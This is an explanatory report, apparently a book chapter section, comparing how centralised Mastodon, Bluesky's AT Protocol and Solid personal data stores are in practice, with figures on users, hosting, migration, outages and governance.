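If Alice wants to leave example.org, she opens an account elsewhere, declares there that the old account is hers, and tells example.org that she is moving. Her old server notifies her followers' servers, which switch her followers to the new account if their software supports this. She can also export the list of people she follows and load it into the new account.

When Alice moves, her posts stay on the old server, as Xavier points out in reply to advocates who say that users can take everything with them. Her address also changes, because it contains the server's name. She has credible exit for most of her contacts but not for her identity or her past posts. Someone who owns a domain and runs a server on it can keep their address, as with email.

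The old server also has to be running when Alice moves. If it closes without warning, she loses her account and her list of followers. Copies of her posts may survive for a while on other servers, but she cannot reclaim them. Mastodon's website lists only servers whose operators promise three months' notice before closing. This helps if the closure is planned, but not if a disk fails and there is no backup.

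### Users, hosts and failures

Raman, Joglekar and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in the Decentralised Web*, used records from a site that checked 4,328 servers every five minutes between April 2017 and July 2018. They report in their detailed results that the largest 5% of servers had 90.6% of users, but in their summary they report that 10% of servers hosted almost half. These figures cannot both be right for the same data. Hosting was also concentrated. The servers were on 351 networks, but three of these served 62% of users, and Amazon's alone served more than 30%.

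The servers were also down 10.95% of the time on average, compared with 1.25% for Twitter in 2007, when Twitter was about the same age and known for frequent outages. Over the 15 months, 21.3% of servers went offline and never returned. On one day, 105 servers were down because their free security certificates had expired.

Raman and colleagues then simulated larger failures. If each post existed only on its author's server, losing ten servers would remove 62.69% of all posts. When they counted the copies on followers' servers, the loss fell to 2.1%, but this assumed people could find the copies through a shared index, which Mastodon does not have.

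Hosting was still concentrated in January 2024, when a network engineer's blog post, *Where is all of the fediverse?* (2024), found that the German company Hetzner hosted over 51% of users. Hetzner remained the largest host even when mastodon.social, the biggest server, was excluded. Many servers sit behind Cloudflare or a similar company, which hides where they really are, so the engineer sent signed requests to almost every server. Each server had to fetch a public key to check the signature, and that connection revealed its address.

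Users are spread more widely across servers than across hosting companies. Xavier examined 21,146 servers in August 2024 and found that the top 20 had half of all monthly active users. Mastodon.social had about 225,000 of the roughly one million total, while 82% of servers had fewer than five active users. *The Federation Fallacy* (Rosenzweig, 2019) found that three servers held 50.8% of accounts in March 2019. Concentration has probably fallen less than these figures suggest, because Rosenzweig counted registered accounts and Xavier counted active users. The Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of entities that together hold a majority, was about 20 for servers in 2024 but only 1 for hosting companies.

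Xavier's figures also allow a rough estimate of the HHI, the sum of squared market shares. Mastodon.social's 22.5% contributes 506 points. The other 19 large servers together hold about 27.5%, which adds at least 40, and the rest add very little. The total is at least about 550, lower than the roughly 800 for email providers. Bluesky, where one company's servers hold about 99% of accounts, would score about 9,800.

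### The migration from Twitter

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 gave Mastodon its best chance to attract users. In *Flocking to Mastodon*, Bin Zia, He and colleagues (2023) identified 136,009 Twitter users who had joined 2,879 Mastodon servers by late November. They saw a "centralization paradox", because 96% of these users were on the largest quarter of the servers. That quarter is about 720 servers, so the concentration is less alarming than it sounds. People with a server to themselves also posted more than twice as much as those on bigger servers, and 4.09% of the newcomers had already changed server, often from a general one to one about their work or interests.

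On average, only 6% of the people a migrant followed on Twitter also moved to Mastodon. The median migrant had 744 followers on Twitter and 38 on Mastodon, though the typical Mastodon account was only 35 days old. The earlier example of services A and B assumed that each person used only one, but Twitter users had the easier option of using both Twitter and Mastodon.

*Straddling Two Platforms* (Peña-Fernández, Larrondo-Ureta and Morales-i-Gras, 2025) found that 99.14% of about 2,000 people who had joined Mastodon still posted on Twitter in the following month. It also compared who followed whom among 15,336 people who joined after Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. They formed 278 communities on Twitter but 1,141 on Mastodon, where they had fewer connections with one another.

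Academics made one of the more organised attempts to leave Twitter, drawing up public lists of colleagues' Mastodon accounts so that people could find one another. Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer (2024), in *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter*, followed 7,542 of these accounts for a year. In November 2022, 7,505 of them posted at least once, but by October 2023 the number had fallen to 2,398. Among the users whose Twitter accounts the researchers could check, most had gone back. *A Herd of Young Mastodonts* (2024) reports a similar share for a broader group, with about 500 of 1,500 newcomers still regularly active.

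Decentralisation was probably only part of the reason. Wang and colleagues found that academics were more likely to stay if they were on a server for their own field or talked to people on many servers. People with a large presence on Twitter were more likely to leave Mastodon, presumably because they had more to go back to. Threads and Bluesky also gave people who disliked Musk's Twitter somewhere else to go.

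Mastodon is still larger than before the Twitter takeover. According to *Why does this chart just go down?* (Birchler, 2026), it had 470,000 monthly active users in September 2022 and about 730,000 in October 2026, an increase of 56%. But about seven million accounts were opened in between, and Birchler, who likes Mastodon and builds tools for it, estimates that only 3–5% of those people still use it. X has an estimated 557 million monthly users.

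Trackers disagree about whether Mastodon is growing, but none of their counts puts it near the size of a major platform. Birchler sees a slow decline since 2023. *Growth of the Fediverse (20260802)* (2026), which uses a different tracker, reports that Mastodon grew 20% in a year to 836,360 users, still far below its peak of 2.7 million. Another tracker, FediDB, counted 966,610 on the same day. By October, FediDB's *Fediverse Software* showed 672,000 on Mastodon and 1.3 million across the whole fediverse, including some obvious bots.

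### Why large servers grow

New users have to choose a server before they know what a server is. On Mastodon's website, the first button now reads "Join mastodon.social" and the second "Pick another server". This makes signing up easier. Given how much defaults mattered in the search experiment, it probably also leads many people to join mastodon.social, the largest server, when they would otherwise have chosen another or given up.

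Running a server also takes time. Hof's *Fediverse Report* for October 2026 describes volunteers rushing to deal with a flaw in PHP, a programming language that some of the software uses. The flaw led the server Bonn.social to shut down temporarily. At TechHub, somebody sent spam from many hijacked accounts, which the moderators could not simply ban because they belonged to real users. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, has been warning operators about AI agents that open accounts in bulk. A large server can divide this work among several people, while a small one may depend on a single person who also has a job.

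Legal duties could add to the burden. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would restrict how social networks treat young people. Hof (2026), in *The Platform, Singular*, notes that it would forbid autoplaying videos and rewards for frequent use, neither of which Mastodon ever had. But Hof thinks server operators could hardly comply, because the proposal assumes one company controls the accounts, the apps and the recommendations. Anders_S (2026), in *EU:s Kids Act kan bli ett fiasko*, contrasts the proposal with the Digital Services Act, an earlier EU law that makes exceptions for small services. IFTAS (2026) has asked for exemptions for volunteer-run communities and small non-profits.

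Protecting children is a legitimate aim, and small servers can be dangerous to them too. But if the law gives the operator of a 50-person server the same duties as Instagram, many operators will probably close their servers, and their users will move to bigger ones or leave. The proposal may change before it becomes law.

### Blocking, local rules and money

A server's operator can block another server, which stops posts passing between the two and cuts the follows that connect their users. Operators can therefore set their own rules and refuse contact with servers whose rules they find unacceptable. This gives people a reason to choose a small server that suits them. It also means a large server whose operator tolerates spam or abuse may lose its connections to others.

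The best-known case is Gab, a social network popular with the far right, which adopted a modified version of Mastodon's software in 2019. Many server operators blocked it, which isolated Gab from much of the fediverse but did not close it. Xavier found that Gab's site had about twice as many visits as mastodon.social in the spring of 2024. *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion* (2026) cites an analysis in which blocking reduced activity on the targeted servers but did not significantly change how toxic their posts were.

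Blocking can also favour large servers. If mastodon.social blocks a small server, the small server's users lose far more contacts than mastodon.social's do, just as a small email provider's users would if Gmail blocked it. Many operators save time by importing shared blocklists, which gives the lists' maintainers some power over the whole network. Users have little say in these decisions. *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (Légitime and Suresh, 2026) describes federated networks as decentralised overall but centralised within each server.

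Most servers carry no advertising, so they lack one of the strongest reasons to grow, which is that large advertising platforms earn more per user. But this also leaves them with little money to pay moderators.

### Threads

Meta launched Threads, its rival to Twitter, in July 2023 and began to connect it to ActivityPub that December. By April 2024 Threads had 150 million active users, about 150 times as many as the rest of the fediverse. But Threads users had to turn on sharing before people on Mastodon could follow them, and at first they could not follow anyone back. Meta later let them follow people on other servers, whose posts it put in a separate feed.

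Counting all of Threads as part of the fediverse would give Meta 99% of the users and raise the HHI to about 9,900. But people on Mastodon can only follow Threads accounts that have turned on sharing. In *Does the FediDB MAU include users from Meta's Thread?*, a discussion on a developers' forum, one participant guessed that only about 10,000 accounts had done so early on, which would be about 1% of the fediverse. Even so, the four most followed accounts in the fediverse in June 2024, including Barack Obama's, were all on Threads.

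Before Threads connected, hundreds of operators had promised to block it. They worried about Meta's use of people's data and about more abuse than volunteers could handle. They also feared a repeat of Google's departure from XMPP, which Ploum presented as a warning in his essay. Rochko welcomed the connection, arguing that it would let people leave Meta without losing touch with their friends.

Each operator could decide for their own server, so people on the fediverse did not have to settle the argument. The weak connection with Threads has probably limited both the benefit and the danger so far, since few people on Mastodon depend on Threads for most of their contacts.

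Meta also has some influence through funding. The Social Web Foundation, which helps to develop ActivityPub, lists Meta as one of its three main funders in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The foundation expects a new version of the standard in late 2026. Meta does not control the standard, which a W3C group maintains, but a protocol with few paid developers can depend heavily on their funders.

### Who owns Mastodon

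For years Rochko controlled the Mastodon name, led work on the software and ran mastodon.social. In January 2025 he announced that he would hand ownership to a non-profit, and he stepped down as chief executive that November. Mastodon's *Trunk & Tidbits, November 2025* (2025) introduced Felix Hlatky as the new executive director.

The change makes it much harder for one person to sell Mastodon the way Twitter's owners sold Twitter. But the same organisation still writes the most popular software, runs the largest server and makes that server the default. Other programmers can copy and change the software, and several have, which limits what the organisation could impose on everyone else.

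Mastodon gets most of its income from donations, including €2.2 million in 2025 from the family of Jeff Atwood, co-founder of the programming site Stack Overflow. It has also begun to sell hosting and support to public institutions. The European Commission already has its own server, and campaigners want other institutions to post on at least one open network, according to Hof's *Fediverse Report* for November 2026. Public customers could provide steadier income than donations, and their posts would give people a reason to use the network.

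### Is federation a fallacy?

Rosenzweig's essay starts from the hope that technically skilled people would each run a server for their friends and family. In March 2019 the average Mastodon server had 642 accounts, far too many people for one operator to know well, and three servers had half of all accounts. Email, XMPP and the web had also centralised. Rosenzweig concluded that networks centralise as they grow, whatever their protocol allows, and that designers can only choose where power is concentrated. Most people will never run a server, so federation mainly gives freedom to those who can.

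Rosenzweig's alternative, modelled on Wikipedia, is "information democracy", in which one main service runs on free software, its community agrees on the rules, and users elect the moderators. Rosenzweig thought Mastodon had failed by its own standard but succeeded by this one, because it had a large open service that could still connect to others.

Defenders of federation reply that servers need not be equal in size, as long as people can leave a bad server and new servers can join. *Where is all of the fediverse?* takes this view of hosting because, although half the users are on servers hosted by Hetzner, different people run those servers and can move them to another company. Masnick's argument about Gmail is similar. Xavier is generally sceptical of the fediverse's promises, but also found it less concentrated than social media as a whole.

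The defenders are right that equal server size is a poor test of decentralisation, and the spread of users across servers since 2019 counts against the claim that centralisation is inevitable. But leaving a server is harder than they tend to suggest, because people lose their posts and may lose their followers. The fediverse is also still small, and nobody knows whether its users would stay this spread out if there were a hundred million of them, with the spam, legal demands and commercial interest that would bring.

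Users can also run a federated server democratically. The members of social.coop, a Mastodon server, own it as a cooperative and vote on how to run it. Most servers, including mastodon.social, don't give their users a vote.

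## Bluesky and the AT Protocol

Bluesky is a social network much like Twitter, where it began as a research project in 2019. By April 2022 it was an independent company with $13 million from Twitter, according to Fortune (2023), and Elon Musk cut ties with it after he bought Twitter. Its engineers wanted people to see complete conversations, so they designed the AT Protocol to let an app collect everybody's public posts in one place, while still letting users move their accounts elsewhere. The company still does most of the collecting and nearly all of the hosting.

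### The parts and who runs them

An account's posts, likes and follows are stored on a personal data server (PDS), which also handles the login. Running one is about as demanding as running a blog. When a user posts, the PDS adds the post to the user's stored data and publishes the change to any machine subscribed to its updates, whereas a Mastodon server would send the post to followers' servers.

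A relay collects updates from every PDS it connects to and merges them into a single stream called the firehose. Anyone can read the firehose, so a new app does not have to connect to thousands of servers. The relay's operator can drop an account or a whole group of servers from the stream.

The AppView reads the firehose and builds an index. When someone opens a thread, the AppView finds the replies, leaves out any that involve a block, counts the likes and sends back the page. It also provides search and notifications. A PDS cannot assemble a thread alone because the replies to a post are on other people's servers.

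Labellers attach labels such as "spam" or "graphic" to posts and accounts, and each user's app hides or covers the labelled items according to their settings. People can subscribe to several labellers, much as Masnick proposed in 2019, but Bluesky's own app always applies Bluesky's labels. The last part is the PLC directory, which records where each account is hosted and which cryptographic keys control it.

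The best-known independent operators are Blacksky, which grew out of a community of Black users, and Eurosky, a European non-profit project.

| Part | What it does | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| PDS | Stores an account's data and handles login | Bluesky for about 99% of accounts; Eurosky, Blacksky and many small hosts for the rest |
| Relay | Merges updates from all servers | Bluesky, Blacksky and several volunteers |
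| AppView | Builds threads, feeds, notifications and search | Bluesky for most users, Blacksky for some |
| Labeller | Marks posts and accounts for filtering | Bluesky, Blacksky and many volunteers |
| PLC directory | Lists each account's server, handle and keys | Bluesky, which plans to hand it over |

### Signed posts and movable accounts

The PDS arranges each account's public data as a tree. Every branch has a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from everything below it, so changing even one old post would change the hash at the top. The PDS signs the top hash with the account's key. Anyone who gets a copy of the data, even from a stranger, can check that nobody has altered it.

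Every account also has a permanent identifier, a random-looking string that usually begins with "did:plc". Follows and replies point to this identifier rather than to a server. To move, a user copies their data to a new PDS and updates their entry in the PLC directory to point to the new PDS. Their followers do not have to do anything. In principle, this is a much better form of credible exit than Gmail or Mastodon offers.

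The directory accepts an update only if one of the account's "rotation keys" has signed it. Bluesky holds these keys for nearly all of its users, so most of them need its help to move their accounts elsewhere. An early version of the protocol kept people's data and keys on their phones, but Bluesky's engineers now think most people would lose their keys or have them stolen. A company that holds the keys can also let people reset a forgotten password by email.

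A user can prepare for a dispute by adding their own rotation key and keeping a backup. *Introducing Hubble* (fig, 2026) explains that a user who has done both can recover their account even after their PDS has disappeared. Volunteers have written tools that make this easier, but people rarely plan how to leave a service they are happy with.

Handles, the names people see, are less portable than identifiers. Each handle is a domain name, and people who own a domain can use it as their handle. Most users have a handle ending in bsky.social, a domain Bluesky controls, so Bluesky could give their handle to someone else.

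### Lemmer-Webber's critique

Christine Lemmer-Webber co-wrote ActivityPub, the protocol behind Mastodon. In *How decentralized is Bluesky really?*, Lemmer-Webber (2024) praised Bluesky as a replacement for Twitter but concluded that it was neither decentralised nor federated. In email and ActivityPub, a server delivers each message to the servers that need it, which Lemmer-Webber calls "message passing". The AT Protocol instead uses a "shared heap", which resembles a post office where everyone leaves their letters in one pile and people who expect mail have to search the whole pile.

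Bluesky's approach of searching a complete copy of the network's posts is efficient when one company does it for everyone, but it takes far more storage if everyone does it themselves. If 1,000 people each run a complete copy and post once, every copy holds 1,000 posts, for a total of 1,000,000. If their servers instead deliver each post only to its author's 50 followers, the total is 50,000. Doubling the number of people, with 50 followers each, quadruples the total to 4,000,000 with complete copies but only doubles it to 100,000 with delivery to followers.

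In a second essay, *Re: Re: Bluesky and Decentralization* (2024), Lemmer-Webber considered a smaller case in which 26 people each send one message a day to one other person. Delivery takes 26 messages a day, while the shared heap takes 676. With a million self-hosting users, five newcomers would add five messages a day under delivery and 10,000,025 under the shared heap.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that everyone wants a complete copy. If the same 1,000 people share ten complete indexes, the indexes hold 10,000 posts in total, fewer than delivery to followers would require. The shared heap needs more storage than delivery to followers only when there are more than 50 complete copies, because each person in this example has 50 followers. The argument therefore allows for a few dozen competing operators but rules out thousands of small ones that each hold every post, although no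 Mastodon server holds every post either.

A small operator could index only part of the network, but its users would miss replies from the rest of it. Lemmer-Webber finds this odd, because Bluesky's engineers had justified their design by pointing to Mastodon's missing replies.

Costs in late 2024 made the problem look urgent. The storage a relay needed grew from one terabyte in July to about five in November. Lemmer-Webber found a ready-made server of that size for about $55,000 a year, though a Bluesky engineer pointed out that the storage alone could cost as little as $512 a month. Relay operators would also have to filter out spam and illegal material for the entire network. Lemmer-Webber thought a large corporation would probably always have to be at the centre.

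Some features, including direct messages, did not use the shared heap. Direct messages went through Bluesky's own servers, wherever the two accounts were hosted, and were not end-to-end encrypted. Blocks were public because every AppView had to know who had blocked whom, so anyone could look up everyone who had blocked a particular user. Under the ActivityPub specification, servers should not notify people of blocks, for fear of retaliation.

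### Newbold's reply

In *Reply on Bluesky and Decentralization* (2024), Bryan Newbold, a protocol engineer at Bluesky, accepted much of this, acknowledging that almost everyone used Bluesky's servers, relay and app, that direct messages were fully centralised, and that nobody was happy about public blocks. By then, a relay needed about 16 terabytes to store everything.

Newbold's main defence is that a successful public network will always attract somebody who indexes all of it, as the web did with Google Search and RSS did with Google Reader. The indexer can capture the network unless the designers plan for this and give every indexer equal access to the data, so that a second company can replace the first. Newbold also doubts that people would leave Twitter for a service with incomplete threads and late notifications. Bluesky never meant the whole network to run on small home computers.

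Newbold added that a large index need not belong to a business, since non-profits such as Wikipedia, Signal and the Internet Archive run big services. Lemmer-Webber replied that these organisations are efficient but still expensive to run. Signal's estimate that its service costs $50 million a year supports this, though a new AppView would start with far fewer users than Signal has.

They also disagreed about who controls users' keys. Lemmer-Webber had written that Bluesky would always control the keys of anyone who had joined through it. Newbold answered that people who move their accounts can replace every key, and that the company has no control over the account after a 72-hour recovery period. Newbold seems to be right about the protocol. Lemmer-Webber's remaining worry is that Bluesky, or a company that buys it, might refuse to let people change their keys.

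Part of the exchange was about the meaning of "decentralisation". Newbold used a definition from Nottingham's RFC, which had taken it from a 1964 paper by the engineer Paul Baran. Under this definition, a network is decentralised if it does not always rely completely on a single point. Lemmer-Webber went back to Baran's paper and found that he had used the term for a hierarchy of hubs that he considered too vulnerable, and had called his own proposal "distributed".

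Despite this dispute, both engineers thought that "credible exit" described Bluesky's aim better than "federation" did. Newbold wrote that the team treats its own company as "a future adversary". Lemmer-Webber objected that the exit is credible only if another organisation can afford to do what Bluesky does.

### Cheap relays and expensive indexes

Relays became much cheaper to run within six months. In 2024 a relay kept a copy of every account's data because it needed the old tree to check that a new post fitted into it. Bluesky's *Relay Updates for Sync v1.1* (2025) describes a relay that doesn't need the copy. Each update now includes the pieces of the tree that it affects. The relay reverses the change on those pieces and checks that the result matches the previous fingerprint. It needs to store only recent updates, and a full day of them takes up a couple of hundred gigabytes.

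Newbold's *A Full-Network Relay for $34 a Month* describes running a relay for the whole network on an ordinary rented server with 16 gigabytes of memory and 160 gigabytes of disk. The relay kept two hours of updates. On a typical day in April 2025, traffic peaked at about 600 updates a second, and the server used only a small part of its processing power. Hobbyists had already been running relays for months on $19 servers and on Raspberry Pis, which are cheap computers about the size of a bank card. Lemmer-Webber was right about the price of a relay in 2024, but the price did not remain a barrier.

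The saving came from discarding the history, so if a PDS disappears now, its users' posts may be lost. A developer known as fig, who runs a set of volunteer services called Microcosm, is building a public mirror called Hubble to guard against this. It will hold the public data of more than 43 million accounts, but not their images and videos, which would take petabytes of storage. Bluesky gave fig $20,000 to build Hubble and run it for a year, and promised to take it over if fig cannot keep it going. The size of the grant suggests a small group can afford to store the network's text.

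An AppView has to store the network's history and answer queries about it quickly. On 2 December 2026, bskycheck's *Bluesky statistics* counted 3.5 billion posts, 4.0 billion follows and 19.4 billion likes. If each takes up 300 bytes in a database, which is a guess, they come to about eight terabytes before any search index, spare copies or media. Serving millions of people requires more computing capacity on top of that storage. Calabro's *April 2026 Outage Post-Mortem* (2026) reports that Bluesky's AppView makes a couple of million requests a second to the cache that protects its main database.

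A new AppView with few users would not have that load, so starting a rival to Bluesky is much cheaper than replacing it overnight. In 2025 the newsletter *Bluesky Report* noted that people had for the first time used Bluesky without any of the company's infrastructure, relying on an independent PDS, relay, AppView and app. Keeping a rival going has been harder. Zeppelin, an early independent AppView that covered the full network, later closed.

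### Blacksky and Eurosky

Blacksky has gone furthest towards independence. Rudy Fraser and a small group of developers run a PDS, a relay, moderation services and an app that applies Blacksky's own rules by default. They wrote much of the software themselves, so a bug in Bluesky's software may not affect theirs. Blacksky relies heavily on crowdfunding and volunteer moderators. Bluesky's engineers have also helped it, which suggests that the company is not trying to keep everyone on its own servers.

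Eurosky belongs to a Dutch non-profit, Stichting Modal, and uses only hosting companies based in the EU. It offers a PDS, a tool for moving accounts from Bluesky, and its own app, mu. The Amsterdam research institute Waag Futurelab moved its account there to depend less on Bluesky's standard infrastructure, as it explains in *Why we moved our Bluesky data to Eurosky*. The move changed who stores Waag's posts, but most people still read them in Bluesky's app, which gets them through Bluesky's AppView.

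Few people have followed Waag. Eurosky hosted 40,302 accounts in mid-November 2026, less than 0.1% of the network, according to bskycheck's *Bluesky this week* (2026). About 3% of that week's new accounts (4,357 of 138,076) were opened with independent hosts. That exceeds the roughly 1% of existing accounts hosted outside Bluesky, but at this rate independent hosts would gain only about 227,000 accounts a year on a network of 48 million.

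Bluesky makes it easy for users to ignore where their accounts are hosted. Its app puts new accounts on Bluesky's own servers by default, so newcomers don't have to choose a server, a decision that puts many people off Mastodon. Accounts work the same way on any server, which makes moving easy but gives people little reason to move.

### What kept working in April 2026

Bluesky had two serious outages in April 2026. In the first, on 6 April, about half of its users lost access on and off for about eight hours. Calabro, an engineer at the company, traced it to a new internal program that requested 15,000 to 20,000 posts at a time from the AppView. The part of the AppView that handled these requests had no limit on simultaneous lookups, so the machines ran out of network connections. Attempts to log millions of errors a second then slowed the machines further and caused repeated crashes.

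The second was an attack that flooded Bluesky with traffic. Bluesky (2026) reported that it learned of the attack at about 11:40 p.m. Pacific time on 15 April and that the attack disrupted feeds, notifications, threads and search. It reported that the app became stable again at about 9 p.m. the next day, although the attacks continued.

Blacksky stayed up during the DDoS attack on Bluesky, and its team had a "significant spike" in requests from Bluesky users who wanted to move, according to TechCrunch's *Bluesky confirms DDoS attack is cause of continued app outages*. This is the best evidence so far that credible exit works in practice, because people could move to another service and keep their identity and contacts. The fact that Blacksky stayed up also suggests that its app no longer depended on Bluesky's AppView. But most of the people its users followed were still on Bluesky, and many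 of them could not get in to reply.

Having an account on an independent PDS was not enough to keep access. At least one Eurosky user also reported losing it, as expected for anyone who reads the network through Bluesky's AppView.

Other apps had mixed results. *AppView-less Does Not Mean Decentralized* (Nighthaven, 2026) reports that the blogging service Leaflet kept working because it stores articles on users' own servers and can fetch them without Bluesky's AppView. RedDwarf, which also avoids Bluesky's AppView, failed. It gets its lists of replies and followers from Microcosm's indexes, and Nighthaven infers that either these or the relay behind them had stopped. Nighthaven too quickly dismisses the possibility that RedDwarf itself was at fault. Even so, the essay is right that an app gains little resilience by replacing one index with another if it can't switch between them.

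### The identity directory

The directory is the only part of the network with no working substitute. Bluesky's engineers first called it a "placeholder" and hoped to replace it, but tens of millions of accounts now depend on it. A few people instead use an identifier based on their own web domain, and they depend on whoever controls that domain.

The directory's operator cannot forge a change to an account without one of the account's keys. Independent developers keep copies of the directory's history, so they would notice if somebody rewrote it. But the operator could refuse to record an update, which would stop a user from moving their account to another server.

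In September 2025 Bluesky said it would help set up an independent body to run the directory. A year later the PLC organization (2026) announced that it formally existed as a Swiss association, which has no owners or shareholders. It had a bank account and five board members but had not yet taken over the directory. Newbold is on the board, and another member has a very small investment in Bluesky. The others include a co-founder of Let's Encrypt and a lawyer who has worked on internet governance. Bluesky paid the start-up costs, and the association wants other funders.

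Bluesky now runs the directory and holds most of the keys that can change it. After the transfer, it will no longer run the directory but will still hold those keys. If it refused to sign a user's move, an independent directory would have no valid update to record.

Other bodies are taking on parts of the protocol's governance. The IETF has a working group on it, and in November 2026 the organisers of the protocol's annual conference announced that they had filed to form the Atmosphere Community Cooperative in Canada. Werdmuller (2026), in a post welcoming the cooperative, argues that newsrooms should not depend on technology that a single owner can manipulate, and that several independent organisations in different countries make the protocol safer to build on. That seems right for the protocol's rules, but a cooperative that doesn't run a large AppView has much less influence over what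 Bluesky's users see.

### Users, money and a new chief executive

Bluesky had 48.0 million registered accounts on 2 December 2026, but far fewer people use it regularly. In the week of 9–15 November, bskycheck counted 2.74 million active accounts, of which 1.29 million posted. Its *Bluesky in numbers* (2026) lists 1.10 million active accounts for Saturday 24 October. These activity figures probably leave out many people who only read, because reading creates no public record.

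Estimates of app use are higher but falling. The analytics company Similarweb estimated that 10.4 million people used the mobile app in June 2026, 27% fewer than a year earlier, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (Syzov, 2026). The monthly average was 22.1 million in the last quarter of 2024, when many people left X after the US election. Bluesky still has more active accounts in a week than Mastodon has in a month.

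Falling use matters more to a company with investors than to a Mastodon server that runs on donations. After the money from Twitter, Bluesky raised $8 million in 2023 in a round led by the venture firm Neo, and $15 million in 2024 in one led by Blockchain Capital. It sells domain names for use as handles, and in 2024 it announced plans for paid accounts. It does not seem to publish its income. Bluesky is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh the public good against profit, but its investors still expect a return.

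Lemmer-Webber expected Bluesky to turn to advertising, and quoted a Bluesky employee who thought such a company would be hard to sustain without it. But on an open network, anyone can write an app that leaves the advertisements out. Twitter faced a similar problem with outside apps and eventually closed its interface to them. Bluesky's investors could one day push for the same, and its users might support them. Lemmer-Webber noticed in December 2024 that many users were angry to learn that strangers could copy their posts to train AI models.

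Jay Graber, who had led Bluesky since 2021, stepped down in 2026. Toni Schneider, a former head of Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, took over temporarily. In July, Moon (2026) reported in *Bluesky has an official CEO again* that the appointment had become permanent. Schneider may well keep the network open, and Syzov notes that the company wants the protocol to support many apps besides its own. But Lemmer-Webber had been confident in Bluesky partly because of Graber, and Newbold had warned against basing trust in the protocol on who was running the company.

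### Where control remains

Relays are no longer a single point of control, because a volunteer can run one for the price of a phone contract. Hosting is extremely concentrated, with a Herfindahl–Hirschman Index of about 9,800, but users can change host without losing their contacts if they have prepared or if Bluesky cooperates.

The AppView gives Bluesky the most power from day to day. It determines which posts and accounts nearly everyone sees, including users on other companies' servers. If Bluesky's moderators remove a Eurosky user from its AppView, that user keeps their data and can still reach people through Blacksky, but most of their audience no longer sees them. Blacksky has shown that a rival AppView is possible, so Bluesky's control isn't exclusive in Nottingham's sense. That control persists largely because Bluesky's app is the default and most people have no reason to look for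 another.

The keys matter more if the company turns hostile. Bluesky could stop outside relays from reading its servers, much as Google cut its users off from XMPP. Independent services would then lose new posts from about 99% of accounts. A mirror like Hubble could restore those users' old posts, but they could keep their identities when they moved only if they had already added their own keys. Bluesky could reduce this risk now by helping every user add a spare key at sign-up, though many people would probably lose it.

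## Solid and other personal data stores

Bluesky lets people choose where to store their public posts. Some engineers want to extend this choice to private data such as photos, diplomas and medical records. Each person would keep this data in a store they control, and applications would need permission to use it. Tim Berners-Lee's Solid project, which began at MIT in the mid-2010s, is the best-known attempt. In principle, someone who disliked a photo site could open the same albums in another one without exporting anything. Few people use Solid so far, and its most ambitious public deployment, in the Belgian region of Flanders, has struggled.

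### How an application gets permission

Solid users keep their data in a "pod", short for personal online data store. The Solid Project's *Solid Protocol* defines storage as a set of web addresses with controlled access, so every photo or document has its own address, like a web page. People can run their own pod or choose a provider. *Assessing the Solid Protocol in Relation to Security and Privacy Obligations* (2022) compares these providers to cloud storage services and notes that users can move between them.

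A Solid user's identity is a web address called a WebID. It leads to a profile that names the service where the user logs in. Access rules in the pod specify who may read, add to or change each item. An item without its own rules follows those of its folder.

Morgan, Coburn and Bosquet (2022), in *Solid-OIDC Primer*, work through an example in which Alice uses a website called Decent Photos to look at an album in Bob's pod:

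1. Alice gives Decent Photos her WebID. The site reads her profile and finds her login service.
2. The site sends her browser to that service, where she logs in. Decent Photos never sees her password.
3. The login service gives Decent Photos a token that confirms who she is. The token works only with a cryptographic key that the site holds, so a thief who copied the token alone could not use it.
4. Decent Photos asks Bob's pod for the album. The pod refuses and names the server that grants access.
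5. That server checks the token and reads Alice's profile to confirm that she really uses this login service.
6. Bob has already given Alice permission, so the server issues an access token, and Decent Photos uses it to fetch the album.

Alice, Bob and the website can all use different companies, and none of them needs a contract with the others. But Alice's WebID is at her pod provider's domain. As with email, if she changes provider, she may lose the address used to identify her in Bob's access rules, unless she uses her own domain.

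### The objections of 2012

The idea is older than Solid. In the late 1990s, start-ups called infomediaries offered to hold consumers' data and negotiate with companies on their behalf, but nearly all had failed within five years. *A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures* (Narayanan, Barocas and colleagues, 2012) tries to explain these failures and the poor record of later projects. Most of its objections also apply to Solid.

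One problem was cost, because small providers lack a large company's economies of scale. Storage costs are now less of a problem, as the $20,000 grant for a mirror of Bluesky's public data suggests, but somebody still has to pay for security, customer support and legal compliance.

It is also hard to search, detect fraud or recommend things when no one can see all the data. Bluesky avoids this problem by indexing everybody's posts, which it can do because they are public. In *Graffiti* (2025), Henderson, Karger and Clark describe a newer system that also keeps people's data outside the applications. They accept that apps built this way cannot produce a feed like TikTok's, which requires analysing billions of posts. *Improving Data Minimization through Decentralized Data Architectures* (2023) proposes letting a central service calculate statistics across many personal stores under privacy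 controls, and points out that this is not part of Solid's design.

Narayanan and colleagues also thought these systems were too difficult for most people, who had to install software and could easily leave it insecure. Hosted pods and web apps have largely solved that problem. However, more control still means more decisions, and people may make them carelessly, as many do when they click whatever makes a cookie banner disappear.

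Weak incentives have been harder to overcome. Narayanan and colleagues suspected that projects failed most often because they relied on a role that nobody had an economic reason to fill. A company that earns money from targeted ads has little reason to give up its own copy of people's data. An infomediary also needs both consumers and businesses to deal through it, and either side can bypass it. If a shop offers a discount to customers who hand over their data directly, some will accept, and the infomediary becomes less useful to everyone else.

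The last major objection was that an application can copy whatever it reads. Bob can withdraw permission for his album, but this does not delete any copy Decent Photos has already made. In Morgan and colleagues' example, Bob let Alice use any web app, so he may never have heard of the company that now has his photos. Access rules cannot solve this problem, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, partly does. A company needs a legal basis to keep or reuse personal data, and people can often demand its deletion, although Bob would first have to find out which company has his photos.

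Narayanan and colleagues doubted that people could have total control of their data. A person who rents a cloud server still depends on a company that will obey court orders. A server at home needs backups, a reliable connection, audited software and hardware without hidden flaws. They also questioned whether control is the right way to think about privacy, because people expect information to stay in the setting where they shared it. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a dating profile that turns up in a professional networking app because both apps read the same data. This could happen even if the user's permissions were technically correct.

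### Data vaults for Flanders

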